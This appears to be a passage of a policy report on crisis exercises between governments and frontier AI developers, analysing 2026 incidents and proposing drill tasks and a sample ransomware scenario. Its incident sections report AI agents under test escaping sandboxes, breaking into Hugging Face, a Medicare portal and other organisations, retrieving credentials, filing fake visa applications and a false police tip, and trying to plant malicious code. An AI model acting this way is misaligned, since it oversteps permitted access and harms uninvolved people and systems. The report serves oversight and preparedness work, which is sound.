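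Another RAND report with the same main title, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year. An American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks for government support. Players needed to know whether the company was right, and they wanted a framework for dealing with developers. This supports the European finding about independent assessment. Readers might otherwise give that finding slightly less weight, because the UK AI Security Institute, which has the job of testing models, helped to develop the European exercises.

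*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the three reports, covers ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic, and governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people trying to misuse them. A developer could have told them how much a restriction would hamper ordinary biologists. The participants' highest priority was better surveillance for new diseases, which governments can work on without a developer.

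### Other simulations, some with industry present

On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, ran a simulation at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Players received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference followed, and then indications that China might have achieved AGI. The roles included the CIA, the State Department and China.

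In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), one attendee, Peter Huang, concluded, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual." This is one person's impression, and a classified plan could exist without his knowing. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan covering every such crisis. That seems right, but a less complete plan could still specify whom the laboratory should call.

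Some simulations include companies as roles. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game, players represent governments or technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years and found that corporate and national interests were hard to align. A player representing a company has a reason to object to the government's plan, but can only guess what a real executive would say.

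Real people from industry did attend two events in early 2025. In March, the Canadian government's Privy Council Office and a research centre brought together about 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa. They spent a day on five possible futures for AI up to 2030, ranging from a stall in progress to an uncontrollable superintelligence (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, *AI National Security Scenarios*). The workshop was about long-term risks, so participants did not rehearse an emergency response.

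The French crisis exercise in February was closer to CISA's tabletops. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI (2025) organised it to accompany the international AI summit in Paris. The scenario was a cyberattack on an AI system and its supply chain. Eleven questions guided the discussion among 250 AI and cybersecurity specialists from the public and private sectors, and ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* presents the points they raised as the exercise's essential result. Because it involved so many people and an attack from outside, the exercise was better suited to collecting advice than to finding out whether a particular company would obey an order.

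### What the companies rehearse

Much less is public about the developers' own exercises. Curi reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. Such an attack might start with a criminal using an available model in an unexpected way, or with a company's own agents escaping from internal testing. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

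An OpenAI spokesperson said the company holds preparedness exercises in which teams work through a range of scenarios, and that it does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. The spokesperson did not say whether anyone in the exercises plays a government official, or whether staff practise measures such as closing accounts at night. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an early version of its policy on severe risks, had already made one team responsible for "safety drills". Anthropic declined to comment and may also hold exercises.

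The planning Axios described mainly concerns Congress. Executives believe regulation can't pass at the moment, but they want to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster, so they are trying to educate members now. They expect Democrats to try to shut AI down quickly but run into difficulties, partly because so much of the economy depends on building data centres.

This is sensible planning for a company's political future, but it would not help much on the first night of an emergency. The first call would probably come from the FBI, CISA or the White House, and the caller would ask which accounts were involved and how soon the company could close them.

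Educating Congress could still have some value in a later crisis. A bipartisan proposal would require a "kill switch" for advanced AI, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system. An engineer could explain to legislators that a switch at the developer would not affect open-weight copies. Representatives have also rehearsed for a crisis themselves, in a tabletop exercise on how to respond to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

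A company can usefully rehearse some things without government officials present. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), which draws partly on five RAND tabletops, recommends that frontier developers maintain formal escalation routes so that staff can bring a danger to someone with the power to act. A developer can test such a route by checking whether an engineer on the night shift can reach the executive authorised to withdraw a model.

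### Two plans that may not fit together

When officials rehearse alone, they have to guess what a developer can do. They might decide, for example, that the developer should block all hacking requests except those from security professionals, and assume this will take an hour. The developer may have no reliable way to tell the two groups apart, because a security professional and a criminal can both ask a model to find flaws in the same program. Without an engineer in the room to explain this, the officials might leave believing they had a workable measure.

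A company that runs an exercise alone also has to guess how the government would act. Its staff might assume that the government will send a written order with a legal basis and a list of accounts. In a real emergency, officials might know only that several hospitals are offline and that an investigator suspects the company's model. The company's lawyers could then be waiting for an order that nobody in government is writing, even if the company's and the government's separate exercises had both gone well.

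If players ask what the developer would do, the facilitator has to invent an answer, which can make the crisis easier or harder than it would be in reality. In RAND's scenario about the American company and AGI, players considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. A real executive could have said whether the data would help and what conditions the company would accept in return.

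The absent side also can't refuse the other side's demands. The European officials worried about the consequences of acting against a national champion, but they didn't have to argue with its chief executive, who might have threatened to move the company abroad or offered a compromise they hadn't considered. The Shoreham evacuation exercise had the same limitation because it used stand-ins for county officials.

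### Why hold them anyway

One-sided exercises are easy to arrange. RAND's Robot Insurgency game lasts two hours, needs as few as ten players and requires no preparation from them, so even a deputy secretary might have time to take part. RAND can therefore repeat a scenario with different groups, and a difficulty that recurs across several groups is more convincing evidence of a problem than one that came up once.

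People can also speak more frankly when the other side is absent. A minister may admit that the government backed the wrong company, but probably not in front of that company's executives. Developers have similar reasons to look for their own weaknesses before inviting a regulator to watch. The Ottawa workshop gave speakers some protection even with industry present, because it followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

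Girven, one of the researchers involved in RAND's games, argues that staged crises bring structured feedback to a policy field that is still largely speculative. In a one-sided exercise, however, participants get feedback only from each other. This can show officials that they disagree about what counts as a crisis, but it can't correct a mistake they all make about the technology.

This makes one-sided exercises most useful as preparation for joint ones. Officials who have already argued about what counts as a crisis don't need to take up developers' time with it, and can bring specific questions about records and accounts. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players ready-made playbooks to criticise. Officials could correct such a playbook among themselves and then pass it to the developers, whose engineers could mark the steps they can't carry out.

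## The AI incidents of 2026 as unplanned tests

Between April and August 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute acted on real computer systems and people without permission. Unlike in a planned exercise, nobody had announced a date or listed the participants beforehand, so developers and officials had to find each other and decide what to disclose. The known harm was small, but dates are public for several of these incidents and for none of the AI exercises.

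### Official channels in 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), the order invited developers to provide early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, told the Treasury to form a clearing house for software flaws, and ruled out mandatory licensing. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential services would share the flaws that AI systems find (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In August the leading companies agreed to a voluntary framework for government review of new models. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that the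 administration does not plan to publish the framework.

These channels mostly dealt with unreleased models and flaws in other people's software. A developer whose agent had broken into someone else's system could use the voluntary reporting form in CISA's 2025 playbook, but nobody had set up a dedicated channel for that kind of incident.

The government began designing a system for reporting AI incidents only after the agents' known incidents had come to light. In September, six frontier developers joined Trump's Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). It adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to work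 out how the government should handle advanced AI (Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, will build a system through which developers warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from 1 January 2027 New York will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But California's definition mostly covers events that kill or injure someone or raise the risk of a catastrophe. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, reports that state officials said the year's best-known incident, at the AI company Hugging Face,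 fell below the threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing its law will affect AI governance well beyond the state, so other governments may copy the threshold.

### What happened, and when

In June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents left an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Meta disclosed a similar break-in a week later.

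Two more Anthropic incidents involved public websites. In one, a test model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them. In the other, a made-up tip about an unsolved murder went to the Philadelphia police and ended up in their spam folder.

According to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute took 19 unauthorised actions involving real people or organisations. These occurred in 10 of the 122 test runs the institute examined. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the maintainer rejected the code.

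An empty cell in the table means that no public source found gives the time.

| Incident | Activity | Discovery | Containment | First notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | | 10 September | 24 September |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | From early May | | | | 21 July |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 23 July | | 30 July |
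| Another company's systems (Meta) | | | | | Early August |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | July | 28 July | Within about an hour | Government ran the tests | 4 August |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | | 8 October | 9 October |
| Weaknesses in cryptography (Anthropic and OpenAI) | | | | Before 5 December | 5 December |

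The Medicare dates are in Australian time. OpenAI's researchers traced the agents' behaviour back to the May date given for Hugging Face, but the break-in came later. According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities about the break-in, but the notification date isn't public.

The containment column is nearly empty partly because most of the test runs had probably ended long before anyone read the records, leaving little to contain. Anthropic's containment date comes before its discovery date because it stopped all its cybersecurity tests as soon as it saw suspicious records, a day before it identified all three incidents.

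### Slow detection and slow notification

Australia learned of the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. "It took the company way too long to inform the government," Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said. Kobie (2026) also reported this complaint in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. But the 83 days were made up of two delays with different remedies.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. With the date of the public announcement, from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), it is possible to split up the whole period:

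| Stage of the Medicare case | Days |
|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally | 54 |
| OpenAI's record until its email to the Australian government | 29 |
| Email until the prime minister's office heard | 9 |
| Prime minister's office until the public announcement | 5 |

The 54-day delay was a detection problem. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing what it called "billions" of past agent runs, a search it began after the Hugging Face incident. Even if it had emailed Australia the day it found the breach, officials would have learned of it almost two months after it happened.

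OpenAI took 29 days to notify the agencies, and its explanation for the delay is less persuasive. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a summary of press reports and company statements, reports that OpenAI wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once it had finished investigating. The company has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Organisations in the 2016 Cyber Storm exercise made the same mistake.

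The notice was unreliable even after the wait. In the September email, OpenAI's security team wrote that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. In its later public account, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency needs to know quickly if its credentials have been retrieved so it can change them. OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning in August, marked as provisional, and corrected it later.

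Most of the delay in reporting the false murder tip came from detection. Based on the dates in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police. The police department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, without separating the two delays. Nine days is slow for an email about a false murder tip, but if Anthropic had sent it within one day, the police would still have waited 73 days.

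The visa applications are more troubling because 19 of the 20 came in August, after Anthropic had disclosed its three break-ins on 30 July and promised to expand continuous monitoring of test records. Its July review covered cybersecurity tests, so a model filling in a government form presumably fell outside its scope. The new monitoring may also have taken time to build. Anthropic found the applications in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, between one and two and a half weeks later. It has since turned off internet access for its model, Claude, in all internal testing until it is confident that its monitoring works.

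Anthropic was much faster in July, when it identified the three break-ins on a Friday and notified the affected organisations on the Monday. However, the earliest break-in dated from April, so detecting it took about three months. Anthropic gives no date for telling a government.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and a misconfigured test had left them connected to the internet. After further investigation, it identified two recurring problems in the models themselves: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and a reckless willingness to cause harm in order to complete a task. Anthropic was right to notify people before it had worked this out. The revision also gives officials good reason to treat any developer's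 first explanation as provisional.

The UK AI Security Institute has the shortest published response time. Staff detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The institute told the public a week later, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms. But the hour starts at detection, and it is unclear how long the agents had been active by then. The institute found that some of their activity had been "sustained". It also had far fewer runs to watch than OpenAI, and had deliberately given the agents internet access, so it had more reason to expect trouble. The result still suggests that monitoring what leaves a test system works much better than reviewing old records. The institute evidently wanted further safeguards, since it is now adding real-time monitoring of the agents.

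The state deadlines apply only to the second kind of delay. If they had covered these incidents, OpenAI's 29 days would have been too long under either law, while Anthropic's nine days would have met California's deadline but not New York's. Neither state could have penalised the 54 or 72 days before discovery, because the deadlines start only when a developer discovers an incident. This also gives a company that rarely checks its records a small advantage over a diligent one, because it finds fewer incidents to report.

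### Could people be reached?

OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. It went to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours later. The agency's cybersecurity staff began checking the claim on Monday, confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, and reported it to the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for national cybersecurity.

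Services Australia's security centre operates around the clock, so staff there could have acted on the email at 2.42 a.m. if it had reached them. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first message, but Services Australia did not ask for details until 22 September, 12 days later.

Both sides were at fault. OpenAI used a channel meant for strangers reporting bugs, and the agency at first treated the message as if a stranger had sent it. They had better contacts. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman had not mentioned the breach. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it. OpenAI had also taken part in CISA's 2024 tabletop exercise in Reston, which Australia's cyber agency observed. Evidently,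 either the exercise did not give OpenAI's security team a number to call, or the team did not think to use it.

OpenAI also had to inform four agencies separately because Australia had no single contact for the whole country. It told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on the 18th, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on the 24th. Officials trying to judge the scale of the problem therefore had to wait two weeks for the full list.

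The American contacts worked better once Anthropic used them. It told the Philadelphia police on 7 October and met them the next day. It reached the State Department on 8 October and also contacted the new task force, which Trump had announced days earlier. These contacts were easier because Anthropic chose when to make them and the people involved were awake.

Some of the people a developer needs to reach won't be in government. In July, Anthropic initially reached only two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed anything. The British institute had to notify GitHub, where its agents had created fake identities, so that GitHub could help remove what the agents had left there and warn users. Irregular, an outside company, supplied the misconfigured test environments in both the Anthropic and Meta cases. Meta disclosed its case about a week after Anthropic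 notified Irregular, so the warning may have reached Meta through their shared supplier, although neither company has confirmed this.

### Who could decide?

The incidents provide much less evidence on authority. In each case the organisation running the test could stop it without anyone's permission, and Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests within a day of starting to investigate. No published account describes a government ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, or asking a developer to do so and being refused.

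The closest thing to an order was a statement that the US task force issued after Anthropic's October disclosures. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force's leaders wrote that developers must report incidents "immediately", that this was "not optional", and that they would not tolerate delayed notification. They specified no penalty, and the White House's account of the first formal meeting, six days later, did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules. It is hard to find a legal duty in the statement, but it may well have been effective anyway because the developers want good relations with the government.

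"Immediately" is also hard to apply without an agreed definition of an incident. The task force described Anthropic's use of government systems as "unauthorized and fraudulent", while Anthropic stressed that the incidents had minimal real-world effects. Both descriptions are defensible. The visa applications would have fallen outside a rule that covered only serious harm, but a rule covering any unauthorised use of a government system would have applied from the first application, in May.

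Australia had a similar disagreement. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, studied archived versions of the portal and found that any guest may have been able to do some of what the agent did. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was "still unclear" whether the event was a hack. OpenAI's later account, in which the agent ran commands and retrieved credentials, makes a harmless explanation less likely, but nobody has released the agent's logs. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare was the last of the four agencies to hear because OpenAI thought its agents had seen only public data there, which put the case below the company's thresholds for disclosure. In effect, the company decided by itself whether to tell a government agency, using thresholds it did not include in its public account.

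Some arrangements for handling AI incidents may soon change. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) reports that CISA and two other federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to AI incidents the day after the task force adopted its charter. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that on 12 November the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. Reports from victims would provide a check on what developers choose to disclose, but only if the victims notice the attack, which the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not.

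### A disclosure the companies could plan

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they wrote that they had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will move to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

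Security researchers often tell whoever can fix a flaw, usually the company that makes the software, before they tell the public. Widely used cryptography has no single maker and can take years to replace, so it made sense to start with a government that could advise many organisations at once.

The arrangement seems to have worked. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the new standards, which suggests that officials already knew about the discovery. The US also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies evidently reached people through their Washington contacts who could understand a difficult technical finding and act on it. It is unconfirmed whether they went through the coordination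 group announced in July for sharing flaws found by AI.

Neither company gave the date of its discovery or of its first contact with officials, so their notification times can't be compared with Australia's 29 days. The question of authority also hardly arose. As far as the public record shows, the companies agreed with the government about what to withhold, and nobody had to order them to keep quiet or overrule them.

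Secrecy caused problems even in this orderly case. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Organisations that nobody had briefed had to rely on press reports to judge whether they were exposed.

How much to disclose publicly depends on the type of event. In October the task force had told Anthropic to be fully and immediately transparent with the public. Disclosing the cryptographic weaknesses that way would have helped attackers. A reporting system that handles both will need to treat incidents that are over differently from weaknesses that others could still exploit.

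The December case is also an easy one for cooperation. The companies had done nothing wrong, the finding made their models look impressive, and no known attacker was forcing them to act quickly. OpenAI told the US government about a discovery before it told the public, but it took four weeks to tell Australia about its own agent's break-in. Embarrassment is a plausible reason for the delay, but the two cases don't prove it, since they involved different governments and probably different staff.

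### Why these incidents are a biased sample

The dates in the table are not necessarily typical. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that companies decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had breached, and government testers. None of the incidents came to light through mandatory reporting.

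The known cases are also connected, because the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI and Anthropic to search their old records. Those searches turned up the Medicare breach and the three break-ins, which might otherwise still be unknown. This makes the companies that searched look worse than those that did not. Three of the agent incidents in the table come from Anthropic's own tests, which may reflect how hard Anthropic looked as much as how its models behave. A developer with no agent incidents in the table may have had none, or may have kept poor records.

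Detection times are also biased. An incident from August 2026 can appear in a table written in early December only if somebody found it within about four months. Incidents that will take a year to find are missing, so the average delay among known incidents is probably shorter than the true average.

Notification times could be biased in either direction. Companies have more reason to publish dates that make them look prompt, as Anthropic did in July. The Medicare dates are unusually detailed because the delay caused a political row and a senator asked for the documents. If a developer called the right official within an hour, the case might never become public, particularly if it involved classified information.

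The sample is also narrow. Every agent incident in the table began in a test, often with some of the model's usual safeguards switched off, and none involved a criminal or a foreign government deliberately using a model. No published exercise had practised this kind of incident, so these cases can't show whether a rehearsal would have helped, which was the purpose of comparing drills with later disasters. The incidents also put little pressure on anyone to decide quickly. Most of the governments heard about them weeks or months after the agents had stopped. Apparently only the British institute had to stop agents that were still active, and it could do so without asking a company for help.

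## What governments and frontier AI developers would need to practise

Researchers recommended drills for AI emergencies well before AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. Most want governments and developers to practise together, but few specify what participants should show they can do, so a government could follow their advice and still learn very little.

### Proposals for drills and powers

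*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how the US government would handle three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, a foreign state stealing a model's weights, and people getting round a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. The researchers thought warnings could easily get stuck inside the government. A junior official might hear something alarming from an AI company and not know whom to tell, or tell a senior official who doesn't understand why it matters.

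They recommended regular drills to check that warnings reach the right people, give staff realistic practice and expose weak points in procedures. They also wanted a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and written plans with contact details for officials, AI companies and suppliers of computing power. In their loss-of-control scenario, the government should halt development of the model, secure its weights and assemble experts within 48 hours. The first two steps depend on the developer's staff, which is a good reason to include them in the drill.

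The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, put more weight on legal powers. In a September 2025 report, it argued that the British government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis and relies on fragile voluntary commitments, according to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary published by the law firm Burges Salmon. The Centre wanted officials to test the country's readiness regularly with leading AI companies. It also wanted Parliament to pass a law letting officials demand information from those companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models during a crisis. TIME suggested that other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies might copy such a law. A joint exercise would be a cheap way to find out whether a company based in California would obey an order from the British government.

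Legislators have begun to propose such powers. *Alex Sobel's amendment* to a British cybersecurity bill would allow ministers to take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, as a last resort. In the United States, a Democrat and a Republican are sponsoring the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a large developer to restrict or shut down its model after certain serious incidents. The developer would have to maintain the technical ability to do this, but the bill does not require anyone to practise using it.

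Another proposal does mention exercises. An *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June to the annual US defence bill, would have the Defense Department run classified and unclassified exercises on advanced AI and plan how to coordinate with developers in a crisis. Whether Congress adopted it is unconfirmed.

### Planning from many scenarios

Planners have to decide which emergency to rehearse, and preparations for one may be useless in the next. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes identifying capabilities that would help in many different emergencies, without first predicting which is most likely. Defence planners have long used this approach.

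The method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each class, the researchers choose three features that a scenario either has or lacks. For cyberattacks, these are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Three features give eight combinations, and the researchers look for a scenario to fit each. This makes it harder to fill the library with whatever people already worry about. In the 2000s, for example, 12 of 15 American national planning scenarios concerned terrorism.

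The next step is to list the capabilities a government might need, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For every scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions about each capability: does the scenario create a need for it, could a competent government carry it out in time without special preparation, and would the response fail without it? They then score its effectiveness and its harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

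A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. To find measures it is unlikely to regret, it can count the scenarios in which a capability is needed, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. To find only the measures that could change the course of a crisis, it can count just the scenarios in which a capability gets the top score for effectiveness.

In a pilot, coordination measures came first under most ranking rules, especially mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries. But when the researchers counted only decisive measures, containing a deployed model came first, at 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions was decisive in 4%. This is plausible, since reaching the right people helps in almost any emergency but rarely ends one. It would be a reason to practise both coordination and containment.

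The ranking is weak evidence, however, and the researchers say they treat it as tentative. They rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. With 28 scenarios, a full table would have 1,820 cells, each needing several judgments, preferably from several experts. Rating the other 52 capabilities could easily change the order. The researchers also had to guess how well governments would do things that no government has tried.

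The method is still useful to exercise planners, who tend to write scenarios that suit their existing plans. A planner who has just rehearsed a deliberate attack can use it to look up a combination that nobody has tried. Mengesha and colleagues also recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance and checking existing relationships with developers and allied regulators. Both steps require few resources, and neither depends much on the pilot's numbers. The method does not determine when a government should act, so officials and developers have to work that out separately.

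### Six tasks and how to pass them

The exercises and incidents so far suggest six tasks that governments and developers should be able to carry out together. The times and numbers in the table are starting points, since nobody has enough data to set them properly. The first few drills would show whether they are realistic.

| Task | Pass criterion |
|---|---|
| Answer an unannounced call | At a random hour, somebody who can start the emergency procedure answers within 15 minutes and verifies the caller |
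| Agree whether the situation has crossed a threshold | Officials and the developer receive the same evidence, work separately, and reach the same answer within 30 minutes |
| Search the logs | Within three hours of a request, the developer finds at least 36 of 40 planted accounts and wrongly flags no more than two others |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | Within an hour of the decision, the measure works on every route to a test copy, and dependent hospitals and agencies are using their fallback |
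| Warn others | Within two hours of the decision, every listed developer, cloud company and allied agency confirms receipt and knows what to look for |
| Restore the model | Outside testers can't repeat the misuse, and a named person ends the restriction in writing |

The government and the developer should each call the other to test whether someone answers, because OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal reached an address that staff checked once a day. Somebody outside the duty teams should choose the hour at random, and the result should count even if the call falls on a public holiday. The person who answers can verify the caller by ringing back on a number they already hold.

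European officials who rehearsed without a developer found that they had no agreed threshold for a crisis. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would provide one, but it would be hard to use quickly. Among other incidents, it covers unintended behaviour by a model that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and it may take days to establish how much damage was done. The bill also excludes structured testing, so an event like the Hugging Face break-in apparently would not count, as Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out. For the first night of a crisis, officials and developers need a lower threshold based on what they can see, such as the number of hospitals affected. Crossing it might only require everyone to join a call.

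About half the evidence packs in this drill should describe situations that do not cross the threshold, because otherwise players will learn to answer yes every time.

Organisers can run the log search on invented accounts, with the criminals' accounts planted among the rest, so nobody sees a real customer's data. Some of the accounts should belong to customers who reach the model through a cloud company, because the developer may not hold all of those records. Organisers should also count wrongly flagged accounts, since a developer could find all 40 criminals by flagging everyone.

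Withdrawing a model needs the most preparation. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that AI playbooks cover decisions such as when to cut off access to a model or return to an earlier version, and that exercises test those playbooks before companies adopt them widely. Developers have some experience of narrow restrictions. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites as a comparatively minor example. Critical services such as hospitals are not known to have depended on that feature.

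A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records needs another way to summarise them, and staff need to have tried it during a normal shift. If the hospital bought the software from another company, the developer may not know that the hospital uses its model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* lists moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version among the measures officials should consider. But an earlier version may have the same weakness, so testers should try the misuse on it as well. Government agencies also need a fallback, in case officials are using the model to sort reports of the attack.

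Officials and developers can write the order in advance, as Stockton proposed for the electricity grid, and use the drill to test whether engineers understand it.

Other developers need a warning because a criminal who loses one account will probably try a rival's model next. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, suggested that the new US task force and an industry body jointly write notification procedures for major AI incidents. He also wanted a forum for allies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Governments could agree beforehand on the wording of a one-page international warning. That should be much easier than preparing a treaty amendment, and Chatham House cites a US-led one on hydrofluorocarbons whose text was ready years before governments reached agreement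 in 2016.

Organisers are more likely to skip restoration than any other task, because by then everyone is tired and the interesting part seems to be over. But a hospital can't use its fallback forever, and a developer losing revenue will want to resume service quickly. The parties should agree before the exercise who tests the repaired model and who can refuse to turn it back on.

Most of these tasks can be practised without a large exercise. An official could make the call every week and request a log search every few months. A joint functional exercise once a year could test whether the tasks work in sequence.

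### A worked example

The following exercise is an illustration. The developer, Corvane, and its model, Larch, are invented, and nobody has run it.

Criminals are using Larch to write and adapt ransomware, which is spreading through hospitals in Britain and the United States. The criminals have several dozen accounts, some opened through a cloud company. The objectives are to meet the six pass criteria above and to ensure that nobody carries out a forged order.

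About 40 people play from their usual workplaces. They include duty officers from the two countries' cyber agencies and AI testing institutes, an FBI team, and Corvane's security staff, engineers, lawyers and chief executive. The cloud company, a rival developer and one hospital in each country also take part. Controllers play everyone else, including the press.

Participants know which fortnight the exercise will fall in, but not the day or time. It starts at 2:10 a.m. on a Saturday in London, which is 9:10 p.m. on Friday in Washington. Corvane has built a test copy of Larch with invented customers in its logs. Every message carries an exercise label, and anyone can stop the exercise with a code word if a real emergency begins.

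| Time from start | Inject | What players should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A British hospital reports ransomware, and an investigator finds signs that Larch helped to write it. Corvane's first-listed contact has secretly agreed not to answer | Reach Corvane through the backup contact and alert the US agencies |
| 1:00 | Two American hospital groups report the same attack | Compare evidence and decide whether the threshold has been crossed |
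| 2:00 | The FBI obtains 12 internet addresses used by the attackers | Ask Corvane to search its logs; close the accounts it finds |
| 4:00 | The attackers return with new accounts and stolen payment cards | Decide whether to restrict Larch itself |
| 5:00 | The American hospital says its emergency department uses Larch to summarise records | Move the hospital to its fallback before the restriction takes effect |
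| 6:30 | An email that appears to come from a British minister orders Corvane to withdraw Larch worldwide | Verify the order, discover the forgery and warn the other players |
| 8:00 | The rival developer reports a surge in suspicious new accounts | Confirm that the rival already has the warning, or send it |
| 12:00 | Corvane proposes a repaired model, but outside testers can still get ransomware from it with one of ten methods | Refuse to restore the model until Corvane fixes the remaining fault |

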